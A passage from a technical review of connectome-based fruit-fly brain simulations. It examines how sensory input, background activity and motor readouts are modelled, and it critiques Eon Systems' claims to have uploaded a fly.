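This drive is so strong that the rest of the network can hardly reduce a sensory neuron's firing. To block one event in the model, inhibition would have to pull a driven neuron about 62 mV below rest, which would take about 1,400 synapses firing at once. In the real fly, some brain neurons connect back onto sensory neurons. Shiu and colleagues found that the feeding neuron Usnea synapses directly onto the sugar and water taste neurons, and suggested that it may tune their response.

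The chosen firing rate determines almost everything about the input, and nobody knows the right one. Shiu and colleagues therefore tried a range of rates, from 10 to 200 Hz for sugar, 20 to 260 Hz for water and 20 to 220 Hz for touch on the antennae. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* used the same model with taste signals of 25 to 200 Hz, which usually activated less than 1% of the brain's neurons.

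The firing rate also means little without the synaptic weight. When Shiu and colleagues lowered the weight by 30% to test the model, they raised the firing of the sugar neurons to compensate. A 100 Hz sugar signal is therefore partly a model setting, and readers should not take it as the firing rate of a real taste neuron.

The model can miss real effects if the firing rate is set too low and predict false ones if it is set too high. Shiu and colleagues reported the accuracy of their screen of 106 cell types at a drive of 50 Hz, where the model predicted a response for 11 types. At 10 Hz it predicted only 6, and at 200 Hz it made five more false positives.

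### Taste and smell

Taste neurons follow the simplest rule, firing when their patch of the body touches food. With sugar on the mouthparts, Muñoz Arias's simulated fly extended its proboscis in all five runs with each connectome, taking 54 to 81 ms with MaleCNS and 75 to 306 ms with BANC.

The same input can have very different effects in two models of the same animal. Muñoz Arias drove BANC's sugar neurons at 200 Hz with a synaptic weight of 0.275 mV, and so did Minnick and colleagues. MN9 fired at 20.1 Hz in Muñoz Arias's network and at 1.9 Hz in Minnick and colleagues' network, where a 100 Hz input had no effect. The two projects built their networks from different lists of synapses, which may explain part of the difference.

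Sugar on the feet did not make MN9 fire in either Muñoz Arias's simulations or Minnick and colleagues' model. Minnick and colleagues found that the neurons relaying signals from the mouthparts' sugar neurons to MN9 supply 7.6% of its 4,608 input synapses, while those relaying signals from the leg sugar neurons supply 0.02%, or about one synapse. Stimulating the leg neurons more strongly would probably not help, because in BANC the inhibition they send towards MN9 outweighs the excitation for every leg. Eon Systems' brain-only model avoids the problem by having food on the fly's legs activate taste inputs in the brain, so the signal never has to cross the nerve cord.

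Smell needs a more complex rule because an odour has both a strength and an identity. Receptor neurons of the same type send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small cluster in the antennal lobe, and each odour activates a different mixture of glomeruli. DoOR records these mixtures. Lavrentovich (2021) used DoOR in *ALVariability* to drive a model of 3,062 antennal lobe neurons, and Muñoz Arias uses it to decide how strongly each type of receptor neuron responds.

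The rule that Minnick and colleagues use in their arena is much simpler:

$$r_{\text{left}} = 120 + 80a, \qquad r_{\text{right}} = 120 - 80a, \qquad a = \frac{L - R}{\text{mean of } L \text{ and } R}$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the odour strengths on the two sides of the head, the rates are in Hz, and $a$ is limited to between −1 and 1. Every receptor neuron on a side fires at that side's rate, whatever the odour, and the two rates always add up to 240 Hz. The network therefore receives information only about which side has more odour, not about how strong the odour is or which odour it is.

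This rule partly undoes a repair to the wiring, because the repaired wiring gives a realistic response only if the input resembles a real odour. In a real fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours in the memory centre. Minnick and colleagues made the repair by weakening the excitatory local neurons of the antennal lobe, to bring the model close to that range. Afterwards, a test odour limited to 5 glomeruli activated 6% of the Kenyon cells, one limited to 10 activated 16%, and one limited to 20 activated 35%. In the arena, where every receptor neuron fires, the odour activated 68%.

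Muñoz Arias's more detailed rule failed for a different reason. With an odour source 15 mm to one side, the concentrations at the two antennae differed by less than 1%, and the fly did not steer towards it with either connectome. As a rough calculation, if 1,500 receptor neurons on each side fire at about 100 Hz, each side produces about 15,000 spikes in 100 ms, the time over which Muñoz Arias averages the steering neurons' activity. A 1% difference is 150 spikes, but random firing alone would typically make the two sides differ by about 170.

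A strong source right beside one antenna steered the MaleCNS fly only after Muñoz Arias added another descending neuron to the turning command, so a weak signal at the antennae was only one of the obstacles to steering.

The simulated odour also formed a fixed cloud, whereas real odours often arrive in puffs on the wind, which flies use as a cue. Wang-Chen and colleagues tested a published strategy in which a fly becomes more likely to turn upwind the more often it meets the odour, so it doesn't need to compare the signals from its antennae. Their simulated fly came within 15 mm of the source in 9 of 100 trials. They describe this low success rate as similar to that of real flies.

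### Vision

Vision requires the most elaborate simulation, and its signal enters the model well inside the brain. A camera in each of NeuroMechFly's eyes supplies an image, which software divides among the facets. In a real fly, photoreceptors respond to light and send signals to the lamina, which passes them to deeper layers of the optic lobe. BANC and MaleCNS lack the lamina, so a simulation of either cannot start at the beginning of this pathway. Many neurons in the early visual system also do not spike, so the leaky integrate-and-fire model represents them poorly.

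Muñoz Arias and Eon Systems both use a separate model of the optic lobe instead. It comes from Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, who assembled a map of the connections among 64 types of neuron and repeated it across 721 columns, one for each facet. The result has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron has a smoothly varying voltage:

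$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \sigma_{ji}\,\alpha_{ji}\,n_{ji}\,\max(V_j, 0) + e_i$$

The number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $n_{ji}$, comes from the connectome. The sign $\sigma_{ji}$ indicates whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory, and $e_i$ is the light falling on a photoreceptor (zero for all other neurons). A neuron affects others only when its voltage is above zero.

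The connectome does not give the time constant $\tau_i$, the resting voltage $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ or the strength of a single synapse $\alpha_{ji}$. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that these depend only on cell type, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these numbers by training their model of the optic lobe on video clips to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. A second, small network read the estimate from the neurons' activity at one moment at a time, so the optic lobe model had to detect the motion itself.

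Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model without using recordings of neurons, but it agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions and examined the ten that estimated motion best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. They also reproduced the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 neurons. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the unknown parameters at random, the model still predicted the responses to brightening and darkening well but did poorly on the direction of motion. A fly simulation that uses this model therefore gets its motion vision partly from training, even if nobody trained the rest of its brain.

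To connect the two models, Muñoz Arias matches neurons by type and column. The activity of each neuron in the trained optic-lobe model sets the firing rate of its counterpart in the connectome, and Muñoz Arias removes the counterpart's own inputs. Removing them prevents the visual signal from arriving twice, once from the optic-lobe model and once through the connectome's wiring, but it also stops the rest of the brain from influencing those neurons.

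The match depends on good labels. Muñoz Arias surrounded the walking fly with a rotating drum, which real flies tend to turn with. The MaleCNS fly followed the drum in both directions at about 4 degrees a second, but the BANC fly followed it only to the right. Most neurons in BANC's left eye and optic lobe have no type label, so the rule could not be used to find the neurons that should receive the signal.

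An expanding dark disc, which imitates an approaching threat, made the MaleCNS fly's giant fibre on the same side as the disc fire at 114 to 123 Hz. In a later test with all the senses switched on, the disc triggered a take-off signal in all 20 runs, but the rotating drum, which is no threat, also triggered one in 18 of 20 runs. BANC never produced a take-off signal in response to the disc.

These visual tests are open-loop. Muñoz Arias rendered each scene from the position of a stationary fly and then replayed it, so the view did not change when the simulated fly turned. The tests can show that a moving image affects steering, but not that the fly can use vision to correct its course.

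Wang-Chen and colleagues did close the visual loop when they used the same optic-lobe model to make one simulated fly follow another. An object detector and a walking controller linked the optic lobe to the legs, in place of a connectome. On rough ground, the fly could follow reliably only with an added controller that kept its head level, because its body movements otherwise shook the image. Replaying a scene from a stationary fly avoids this problem, which a real fly has to solve.

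Eon Systems also feeds the output of the optic-lobe model into its brain model, but calls the resulting activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Minnick and colleagues skip the optic lobe altogether. They drive 4,192 visual projection neurons, which carry its output to the central brain, with a rate that depends only on darkness:

$$r = \min\big(250\,(1 - \bar{b}),\ 150\big)\ \text{Hz}$$

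Here $\bar{b}$ is the mean brightness, from 0 to 1, over the upper 45% of facet rows in one eye. The rate reaches its limit when this area is 60% dark. A dark wall at a fixed distance can produce the same signal as an approaching object, although Minnick and colleagues call it a looming signal. The rule also gives the same rate to every type of projection neuron on that side, although different types detect different things. In the same team's tests outside the body, driving LPLC2 neurons made the giant fibre fire, but driving LC6 neurons did not.

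### Touch, wind and sound

In Muñoz Arias's rule for head touch, the touch neurons fire when a leg or a probe touches the head, then adapt (respond less as the contact continues) with a time constant of 277 ms. With no command to walk, the MaleCNS fly backed up in 27 of 32 runs when one antenna was touched. With a moderate walking command, touch cut its speed from 9.4 mm/s to between 0.3 and 1.4 mm/s, but at full command it barely slowed. The BANC fly neither backed up nor stopped.

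Johnston's organ, at the base of each antenna, detects wind and sound from the antenna's rotation. Muñoz Arias simulates the rotation as a mass on a spring:

$$I\,\ddot{q} + c\,\dot{q} + k\,q = \tau_{\text{air}}$$

The antenna's angle $q$ depends on the turning force of the air $\tau_{\text{air}}$ and on the antenna's inertia $I$, damping $c$ and stiffness $k$. The antenna responds most strongly at about 200 Hz and stops vibrating quickly. Five groups of neurons respond to different aspects of its motion, some to vibration within a band of frequencies and others to a steady push. In wind, their firing activated the antennal grooming neurons in MaleCNS but not in BANC.

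Shiu and colleagues had no antenna to move, so they drove the antenna's sensory neurons at a single rate. This is enough to test whether a pathway to grooming exists, but not whether the fly distinguishes a breeze from a sound, because that difference lies in which neurons fire. Eon Systems uses "virtual dust" to activate antennal touch neurons.

### Leg position and load

In Muñoz Arias's model, the stretch receptors at the femur–tibia joint of the fly's leg include claw neurons, which respond to the joint's angle; hook neurons, which respond to movement in one direction; and club neurons, which respond to speed in either direction. Hair plates measure how far forward the base of the leg has swung. Strain sensors called campaniform sensilla measure load and reach their maximum firing when the load is a third of the fly's body weight.

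With a maximum firing rate of 200 Hz, these sensors produced the resistance reflex. In MaleCNS, bending the joint raised the firing of extensor motor neurons by an average of 7.5 Hz, and straightening it raised the firing of flexor motor neurons by 4.6 Hz. In BANC, only the response to straightening appeared. With a maximum of 100 Hz, there was no reflex.

The neuron model suggests why a factor of two can matter so much. If $n$ synapses onto a neuron each carry spikes at rate $r$, they raise its voltage above rest by an average of

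$$\bar{v} = n\,W_{\text{syn}}\,r\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the 5 ms synaptic constant. In MaleCNS, 50 synapses at 100 Hz add 4.5 mV, which is short of the 7 mV needed to reach threshold. At 200 Hz they add 9 mV, and the neuron fires steadily. Halving a sensor's rate can therefore silence a pathway completely, and every extra neuron between the sensor and the muscle adds another threshold to cross.

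The reflex depends on a guessed firing rate of 200 Hz, so it is weaker evidence about the real fly than the fact that it still works with different muscles and motors might suggest. Recording how fast these sensory neurons fire during a known push would show whether 200 Hz is realistic.

### Halteres

Halteres are small, club-shaped organs behind a fly's wings that beat in time with them and detect rotation of the body. When the body turns, the moving tip of each haltere experiences a sideways force, the Coriolis force:

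$$F = -2m\,(\Omega \times u)$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the tip, $u$ its velocity and $\Omega$ the rate at which the body turns. Sensory neurons at the base detect the resulting strain.

For the halteres, spike timing matters more than firing rate. In Muñoz Arias's model, haltere neurons spike at fixed points in each beat, and rotation shifts those points earlier or later. A beat lasts only about 4.6 ms, while Minnick and colleagues update their sensory inputs every 50 ms and Eon Systems every 15 ms, which is too slow to convey these shifts.

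Even a fast update does not preserve the timing beyond the first synapse. Input through a chemical synapse in this model fades with a time constant of 5 ms, longer than a wingbeat, so the effects of successive spikes overlap. For one group of haltere neurons, Muñoz Arias added an electrical connection to the wing-steering motor neuron b1. Each haltere spike raises b1's voltage by 10 mV almost at once, enough to make a resting neuron fire on time.

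The same haltere rule had different effects in the two connectomes. In MaleCNS, the halteres alone made the motor neurons of the wing's power muscles fire at about 26 to 30 Hz, producing lift of 1.3 times the tethered fly's weight. In BANC, those neurons fired at 3.3 Hz or less and the wings stopped. Muñoz Arias traced the difference to the two-step excitatory routes from the halteres to these motor neurons. Those routes are 4 to 20 times stronger per haltere neuron in MaleCNS.

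With both connectomes, the halteres produced a force that opposed an imposed roll when their signals could not affect the body's motion, but they did not correct disturbances in a closed loop. One difficulty is that flybody damps rotation too strongly, which leaves little to measure for a sensor that takes one reading per beat. For the stability tests, Muñoz Arias cancelled enough of this damping to make the rotation last as long as in a real fly, but the free-flying body still tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 ms.

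## What to do with sensory neurons that nothing stimulates

Simulated bodies usually stimulate only some of the sensory neurons in the connectome. When Minnick and colleagues put their network into a body, they drove the smell neurons and a set of visual neurons. Another 11,664 sensory neurons, which serve touch, load, joint position, taste and other senses, received no input. In most fly models, a neuron without input never fires, so the neurons that depend on it are silent too.

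Living nervous systems are active even without a particular stimulus. Tang and Juusola (2010), in *Intrinsic Activity in the Fly Brain Gates Visual Information during Behavioral Choices*, recorded from both optic lobes of tethered flies as they chose which of two moving patterns to follow. Some of the activity came from within the brain and accompanied the flies' choice.

The silent default comes from Shiu and colleagues, who set the baseline firing rate of every neuron to 0 Hz. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* describes a test on the Loihi 2 chip in which only about one in 300 neurons were active with about 20 sugar inputs switched on. The active neurons fired at about 30 Hz on average, while the average over the whole brain was about 0.1 Hz.

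If unstimulated neurons stay silent, results are easy to interpret because every spike must come from the stimulus. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* counts any neuron with an average firing rate above zero as activated. That rule would be useless in a brain with background activity, where every neuron fires sometimes.

### How much input wakes a silent neuron

The earlier figure of roughly 160 synapses for waking a resting neuron follows from the neuron equations. Suppose that spikes arrive through $n$ excitatory synapses at the same instant. The neuron's input jumps by $J = n\,W_{\text{syn}}$ and then fades with the 5 ms synaptic constant, while the membrane leaks with its 20 ms constant. Solving the two equations gives the voltage above rest, with $t$ in milliseconds:

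$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\tau}{T_m - \tau}\,J\left(e^{-t/T_m} - e^{-t/\tau}\right) = \frac{J}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

The voltage peaks when its rate of change is zero, which happens after $\frac{20}{3}\ln 4 \approx 9.2$ ms. The bracket then equals about $0.63 - 0.16 = 0.47$, so the peak is only about $0.16J$. The input fades before the slow membrane can respond fully. To cover the 7 mV between rest and threshold, the volley needs

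$$n = \frac{7\ \text{mV}}{0.157 \times 0.275\ \text{mV}} \approx 162 \text{ synapses.}$$

With the lower weight of 0.18 mV that Muñoz Arias uses for MaleCNS, the number is about 247.

These numbers are large for a fly. In the BANC network that Minnick and colleagues built, the average connection has three synapses, so about 50 neurons would have to fire together to activate a resting neuron. The average neuron has only about 207 input synapses. A weak signal disappears unless it is sustained.

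Background activity can greatly reduce the input a neuron needs to fire. If other input already holds the neuron 1 mV below threshold, a volley through about 23 synapses is enough to make it fire. A signal that would die out in a silent network can therefore pass through the same wiring when the network is active.

### Inhibition with nothing to inhibit

Leaving unstimulated sensory neurons silent also hides much of what inhibitory neurons do. An inhibitory spike lowers the voltage of its target, but it can't reduce the target's firing if the target isn't already firing.

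Shiu and colleagues ran into this problem with a cell type called Phantom. Activating Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, but it had no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory type, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, a neuron that helps drive the proboscis motor neuron MN9. Scapula probably inhibits Roundup at rest in live flies, and activating Phantom probably removes that inhibition. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues conclude that their model may poorly simulate any circuit with extensive inhibition at rest.

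Minnick and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They divided the nervous system into 24 regions, drove each at 40 Hz and looked for a response in the others. Synapses join 334 pairs of regions, but only 139 pairs showed a response. Seven regions had no effect on any other. In three of the seven, all in the part of the brain that handles heading and navigation, inhibitory cells supply 71 to 100% of the synapses onto other regions.

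Inhibition does have a visible effect if the experimenter supplies activity for it to suppress. In the same network, sugar made MN9 fire at 1.9 Hz. Adding bitter taste at 100 Hz lowered this to 0.76 Hz, and at 200 Hz to 0.02 Hz. Shuffling only the bitter neurons' outgoing connections removed the suppression, so it depended on where those connections went.

### Fifteen pathways in a silent network

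Minnick and colleagues tested what a silent network could do without a body. They used all 172,433 cells in BANC's connection list, with 11.75 million connections, and kept every constant from the model by Shiu and colleagues. The list includes 6,404 cells that BANC labels as non-neuronal, mostly glia (support cells), but these supply only 0.07% of the synapses. The team later connected the network to a body, which reached 95% of the odour sources.

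The researchers chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew. For each, they stimulated the first group of neurons for three seconds and measured the firing of a target. They repeated every test with nine random seeds, without stimulation, and in null networks that kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but shuffled its partners.

To pass, a pathway had to meet three conditions that the team had written down in advance. The target had to fire sufficiently above its undriven rate, the effect had to be less than half as large in the null network, and the response had to fit the animal's behaviour. Seven pathways passed: sugar and bitter taste, two combinations of looming detectors, two types of steering neuron and a grooming command. Four passed only in part or under special conditions, such as an added electrical connection, and four failed.

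A pathway's share of its target's input largely predicted whether its signal got through. The looming detector LPLC2 supplies 6.5% of the giant fibre's input and made it fire at 44.7 Hz. LC4, another looming detector, supplies 2.2%. It had no effect when driven at 40 Hz, but at 80, 150 and 250 Hz it made the giant fibre fire at 0.5, 9.6 and 19.6 Hz.

These tests are the basis of the team's rule that about 2% of a target's input is enough. The exact boundary is uncertain because the team reports no shares between 0.5% and 2.2% for identified targets. They also point out that the 2% figure depends on the model's synaptic weight and threshold.

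A silent network can leave a sensory pathway barely strong enough to make its target neurons fire. In the sugar pathway, the 38 neurons that relay signals to the two MN9 cells make 349 synapses onto them, or about 175 per cell if the split is even. A single volley needs 162 to trigger one spike, and MN9 stayed silent until the sugar neurons fired at more than 100 Hz.

### Adding a background

Minnick and colleagues then gave every neuron its own random input at 2, 5, 10 or 20 Hz. They compared each driven run with an undriven run at the same background. This table shows the change in the target's firing:

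| Neurons driven | Target | Silent network | 2 Hz background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar neurons of the mouthparts | MN9 | +1.9 Hz | +0.35 Hz |
| LPLC2 (looming) | giant fibre | +44.7 Hz | +24.5 Hz |
| DNg12 (grooming) | front-leg motor neurons | +24.6 Hz | +9.8 Hz |
| DNa02 (steering), left | left-leg motor neurons | increase | −1.35 Hz |
| DNa02 (steering), right | right-leg motor neurons | increase | −1.29 Hz |
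| DNa01 (steering), left | left-leg motor neurons | increase | −1.91 Hz |
| MDN (backward walking) | leg motor neurons | small increase | −1.70 Hz |

Even a 2 Hz background weakened the sugar response so much that it no longer passed the test. The background may have done this by also activating inhibitory neurons, which supply 42.5% of the network's synapses. The test also became harder, because the response had to exceed half of MN9's undriven rate, which is zero in a silent network. The looming response still passed at 10 Hz, but at 20 Hz only the grooming command did.

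Adding a 2 Hz background reversed the effect of the steering neuron DNa02 on the legs. In a live fly, DNa02 shortens the steps of the legs on its own side, so the fly turns towards that side. In the silent network, DNa02 could only add activity, and it excited those legs. With the background, it suppressed them, as the animal's behaviour suggests it should. Driving the DNa02 neurons on both sides lowered the total activity of the legs by 2.27 Hz, which fits the finding that activating both slows a walking fly.

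The DNa02 result narrowly failed the team's own test, which required the change to exceed three standard deviations of the undriven runs. It missed that threshold by 0.004 Hz on the left and 0.055 Hz on the right. But the test was strict, since it compared the average of nine runs with the spread of single runs. Every driven run fell below its control, and the null networks changed by 0.15 Hz or less, so the reversal is probably real in this model.

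Activity in the smell neurons had a similar effect when the team drove single descending neurons in the simulated body. With the smell neurons silent, driving the left DNa01 for two seconds turned the fly 219 degrees to the right. With them firing at 40 Hz, the same drive turned it 86 degrees to the left, the direction a real fly turns. The right DNa01 turned the fly to the right in both conditions. DNa02 was less consistent. It turned the fly towards the driven side only when the team drove the right neuron with the smell neurons firing at 40 Hz.

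Background activity in the smell neurons did not make every neuron's effect more realistic. Activating DNp09 makes real flies walk forward, although in some states it makes them freeze. In the simulated body, activating it sped the fly up by 1.7 mm/s when the smell neurons were silent and slowed it by about 2 mm/s when they were active. A builder who wanted DNp09 to trigger walking would get a better result with the smell neurons silent.

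### Activity that never stops

Some circuits have the opposite problem and keep firing after their input ends. In Minnick and colleagues' unedited network, the smell circuit stays silent if it starts silent and receives no input. But driving the smell receptors at only 5 Hz activates 68% of the Kenyon cells, far more than an odour does in a real fly. When the input stops, 67% remain active.

The cause is a loop in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons carry the smell signal onwards and also excite local neurons, some of which excite the projection neurons in return. The model wrongly represents these excitatory local neurons' electrical coupling as chemical synapses. They also have a median of 3,029 output synapses, compared with 456 for local neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

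No single cell type sustains the loop. Silencing the most influential type of excitatory local neuron reduced the share of Kenyon cells that were active from 68% to 50%, and silencing any one of the other ten types hardly changed it. Silencing all eleven together reduced it to 3%. With the team's repair, which weakens these neurons' output, 8% of Kenyon cells were active at 5 Hz and 4% after the input stopped.

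Such activity can make a result look like learning about an odour when it is not. Minnick and colleagues trained the simulated fly by weakening the synapses of active Kenyon cells whenever a punishment signal arrived. In the unedited network, the Kenyon cells fired with or without the odour. None of 20 flies reached the odour source after punishment without the odour, and none did after punishment with it. In the repaired network, punishment alone changed little and all 20 flies reached the source, but none did after punishment paired with the odour.

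In Muñoz Arias's version of BANC, odour input started self-sustained activity in about 7,900 neurons, or 5% of the network. Two edits stopped this activity: deleting the excitatory local neurons' synapses, as described earlier, and correcting the sign of a neuron called APL. APL normally inhibits the Kenyon cells by releasing GABA, but the rule for assigning signs had made it excitatory.

The APL correction alone would probably not have been enough. When Minnick and colleagues tried it in their network, 42% of Kenyon cells still responded to an odour, so the excitatory loop seems to be the larger part of the problem.

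Asis had to repair the same circuit in FlyWire and describes another programmer's model that needed a similar fix, a change of sign in 151 cells. After making his own edits, Asis checked that no Kenyon cell fired without an odour. He also started every trial of the main learning tests from rest, which stops activity from carrying over between trials but cannot be done in a simulation that has to run continuously.

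Strengthening every synapse to get weak signals through can also cause unwanted activity if the synaptic weight is set too high. Asis raised the weight from 0.275 mV to between 0.37 and 0.39 mV to repeat another group's experiment, and suspected that the few responses he saw came from bursts across the whole brain. For each connectome, Muñoz Arias chose the largest weight that kept the response to sugar selective.

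### The constant drive behind walking

A silent brain also gives a fly no reason to walk. Builders usually supply one by forcing a descending neuron to fire without pause. Muñoz Arias drives DNg100, the neuron that starts forward walking, at 200 Hz. The walking controller turns DNg100's firing rate into a speed command:

$$D = \min\left(\frac{r_{\text{DNg100}}}{150\ \text{Hz}},\ 1\right)$$

At 200 Hz the walking command is already at its maximum, and DNg100's rate would have to fall by more than a quarter before the fly slowed at all. Ordinary inhibition can hardly lower the rate of a neuron that receives such strong artificial input. This may be why touching the antenna barely slowed the MaleCNS fly at full command, even if the touch signal reached the brain.

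The constant drive can also spread to neurons that carry other commands. In BANC, it made the steering neuron DNa02 fire at about 100 Hz and the backward-walking neuron MDN at 124 Hz, and the fly drifted off course. The fly kept moving forward because the controller reverses it only when MDN fires faster than DNg100. In MaleCNS, the same drive did not activate either neuron.

Models of the nerve cord alone also depend on such a drive. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies with a constant drive to the two DNg100 neurons and weak noise. They chose the strength of the drive and two other settings from 132 combinations. The noise was not what kept the circuit active, because opposing leg muscles still alternated when they removed it from the MaleCNS model, with scores of 0.23 to 0.33 compared with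 0.31 with noise.

Observers can easily mistake this drive for a decision by the fly. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* is a hobbyist's account of rebuilding Eon Systems' simulated fly without the company's code. Forced stimulation of P9, another name for DNp09, moved the rebuilt fly forward, but the writer first thought that stimulating the sugar neurons had made it walk towards food. The writer believes that Eon's fly works the same way. In its own description, Eon Systems says that forward speed depends on a different descending neuron, oDN1, and does not mention P9.

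A constant drive is a reasonable way to study what the legs do once a command arrives. Experiments on live flies similarly use light to activate DNg100. But a simulation driven this way cannot show why a fly starts walking or when it would stop.

### Choosing what the unused neurons do

Leaving unstimulated sensory neurons silent remains the best-tested choice. The successful predictions of feeding and grooming came from networks that were silent until stimulated, and the results vary little from run to run. This approach works well for testing whether a strong excitatory pathway exists, but poorly for steering, which can depend on lowering activity that is already there.

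Uniform noise is the simplest alternative, but few groups have tested how it affects behaviour. Minnick and colleagues ran the only broad comparison described here, in which noise corrected the direction of some steering effects but masked the sugar response. The Loihi 2 project ran the whole brain with background firing from 0.5 to 40 Hz, but only to measure how the chip performed with more spikes. Giving every neuron the same rate is also unrealistic, since in a standing fly a touch neuron on an untouched leg and a joint-angle sensor would fire at different rates.

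Firing rates recorded from resting flies would be a better guide, but none of these projects has used them. Minnick and colleagues suggest later adding a background matched to recordings of the brain during walking. The main obstacle, as the hobbyist points out, is that nobody has recorded every neuron in a living fly's brain individually. A recorded rate also includes spikes caused by other neurons, so injecting the full rate into every cell and then letting the cells excite each other would produce too much firing. And if activity changes with what the fly is doing, as Tang and Juusola found, there may be no single set of resting rates to copy.

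Live feedback from a simulated body avoids some of these problems, because a standing or moving body makes each sensor fire at its own rate. Muñoz Arias has taken this approach furthest, and the clearest benefit was in flight. Descending neurons called DNg02 control how far the wings swing, but in the model without sensory feedback they worked almost like an on–off switch. Each extra pair of active DNg02 neurons widened the stroke by 23 to 49 degrees, compared with 1.84 degrees in real flies. With the halteres sending signals, DNg02 in BANC could set lift anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 times the fly's weight whenever the wings were beating. This would be expected if the halteres kept the flight neurons close to threshold, where a small change in command has a small effect.

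Live feedback reaches only the senses that the builder has simulated. It cannot provide signals from a missing gut, and a human emulation would likewise lack signals from any part of the body left out. It also doesn't supply activity that arises inside the brain. Even Muñoz Arias's walking fly, which has many senses, needs the 200 Hz drive to DNg100, and its leg-position sensors are switched off while the ready-made controller moves the legs.

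For now, a builder can at least run each test in silence and again with weak background activity. The looming and grooming pathways gave the same kind of response in both conditions, so those results do not depend on silence. The steering neurons responded differently in the two conditions, so anyone using them to turn a simulated body needs evidence about how active the leg circuits are in a walking fly.

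## Turning neural activity into movement

A motor readout turns the firing of named neurons into movement. Builders have used three kinds. The simplest uses the firing of a few descending neurons to set a speed or a turning rate, and a ready-made controller moves the legs. A more demanding kind sends each motor neuron's spikes to the joint that its muscle moves in a real fly. The third kind is a trained decoder, an artificial network that learns to turn whatever activity the connectome produces into useful movement.

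How much of the movement the connectome controls depends on the readout. With control handles, the connectome can only select and adjust movements already built into the controller, whereas with motor neurons it has to supply the timing and force at every joint. A trained decoder can learn to compensate for errors in the neural activity it receives, so good movement is then weak evidence about the wiring.

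### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company that hopes eventually to emulate human brains, showed a video of what is now the best-known simulated fly with control handles. The fly walks across a sandy surface towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae with its front legs when dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. Its brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, which ends at the neck, and its body is NeuroMechFly.

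Brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms. Events in the simulated world first set the firing of sensory neurons. Taste cues that are invisible in the video lead the fly to the food, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The brain model then calculates its response, the software reads a few output neurons, and the body moves for 15 ms before the next exchange. Each output has a fixed job:

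- DNa01 and DNa02 steer.
- oDN1 sets the forward speed.
- Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1, start grooming.
- The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.

These signals all adjust controllers and do not specify where a leg goes. Eon says the controllers learned to imitate the movements of real flies. For walking, Eon slightly modified the controllers that come with NeuroMechFly, and the published versions of those controllers replay steps filmed in a real fly. Whether the controllers learned the steps or replay them, the path of each leg comes from outside the connectome.

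The video also shows neurons lighting up beside the fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), a critique from an organisation that works on brain emulation, points out that this display comes from the separate optic-lobe model. Eon itself calls that model's contribution "decorative", so most of the activity viewers see does not steer the fly.

Eon defends its readout by comparing it to driving a car. The positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake are enough to predict much of what a car will do without modelling combustion in the engine. Similarly, a few descending neurons may be enough to predict where a fly goes. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but a simulated body would respond to the same commands in the same way whatever produced them, so a plausible route is not much evidence that the commands came from a working fly brain.

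Eon describes several limits in its technical post. It chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body, and suggests that recordings from live flies could replace these guesses. Descending neurons are also less independent in a real fly, which has over 1,000 of them, and activating one that works as a command recruits many others. The model has no hunger, arousal, hormones or learning, and the brain and body exchange information every 15 ms, which may be too slow for some behaviours. A looming object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape movement.

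A simulated brain's commands are of little use without a working way to turn them into movement. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, the hobbyist who rebuilt Eon's fly stimulated the antennal sensory neurons and used a home-made calculation to try to turn the response into front-leg positions. The legs moved so wildly that a reader compared them to break-dancing. The hobbyist suspected that the problem was the calculation of leg positions and collisions, not the brain model.

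### What the announcement claimed

Eon claimed more in its publicity than in its technical post. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released the video first. The accompanying text, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". On 8 March the company's chief executive declared that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly from only four ingredients: the graph of connections, weights based on synapse counts, the signs of the connections and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

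That list leaves out the controllers that move the legs and the hand-chosen links to them. Andregg did mention some caveats, including that the company could not trace the actual motor neurons and that the fly could not form long-term memories. The technical post, which followed on 10 March, describes the controllers and links and warns against taking the work as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behavior.

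The 91% figure probably does not describe the embodied fly, since it matches the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues' brain model got right without a body. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, objected that Eon's post never explained the figure, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge. Wissner-Gross writes that the same model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which matches its score in the feeding screen alone.

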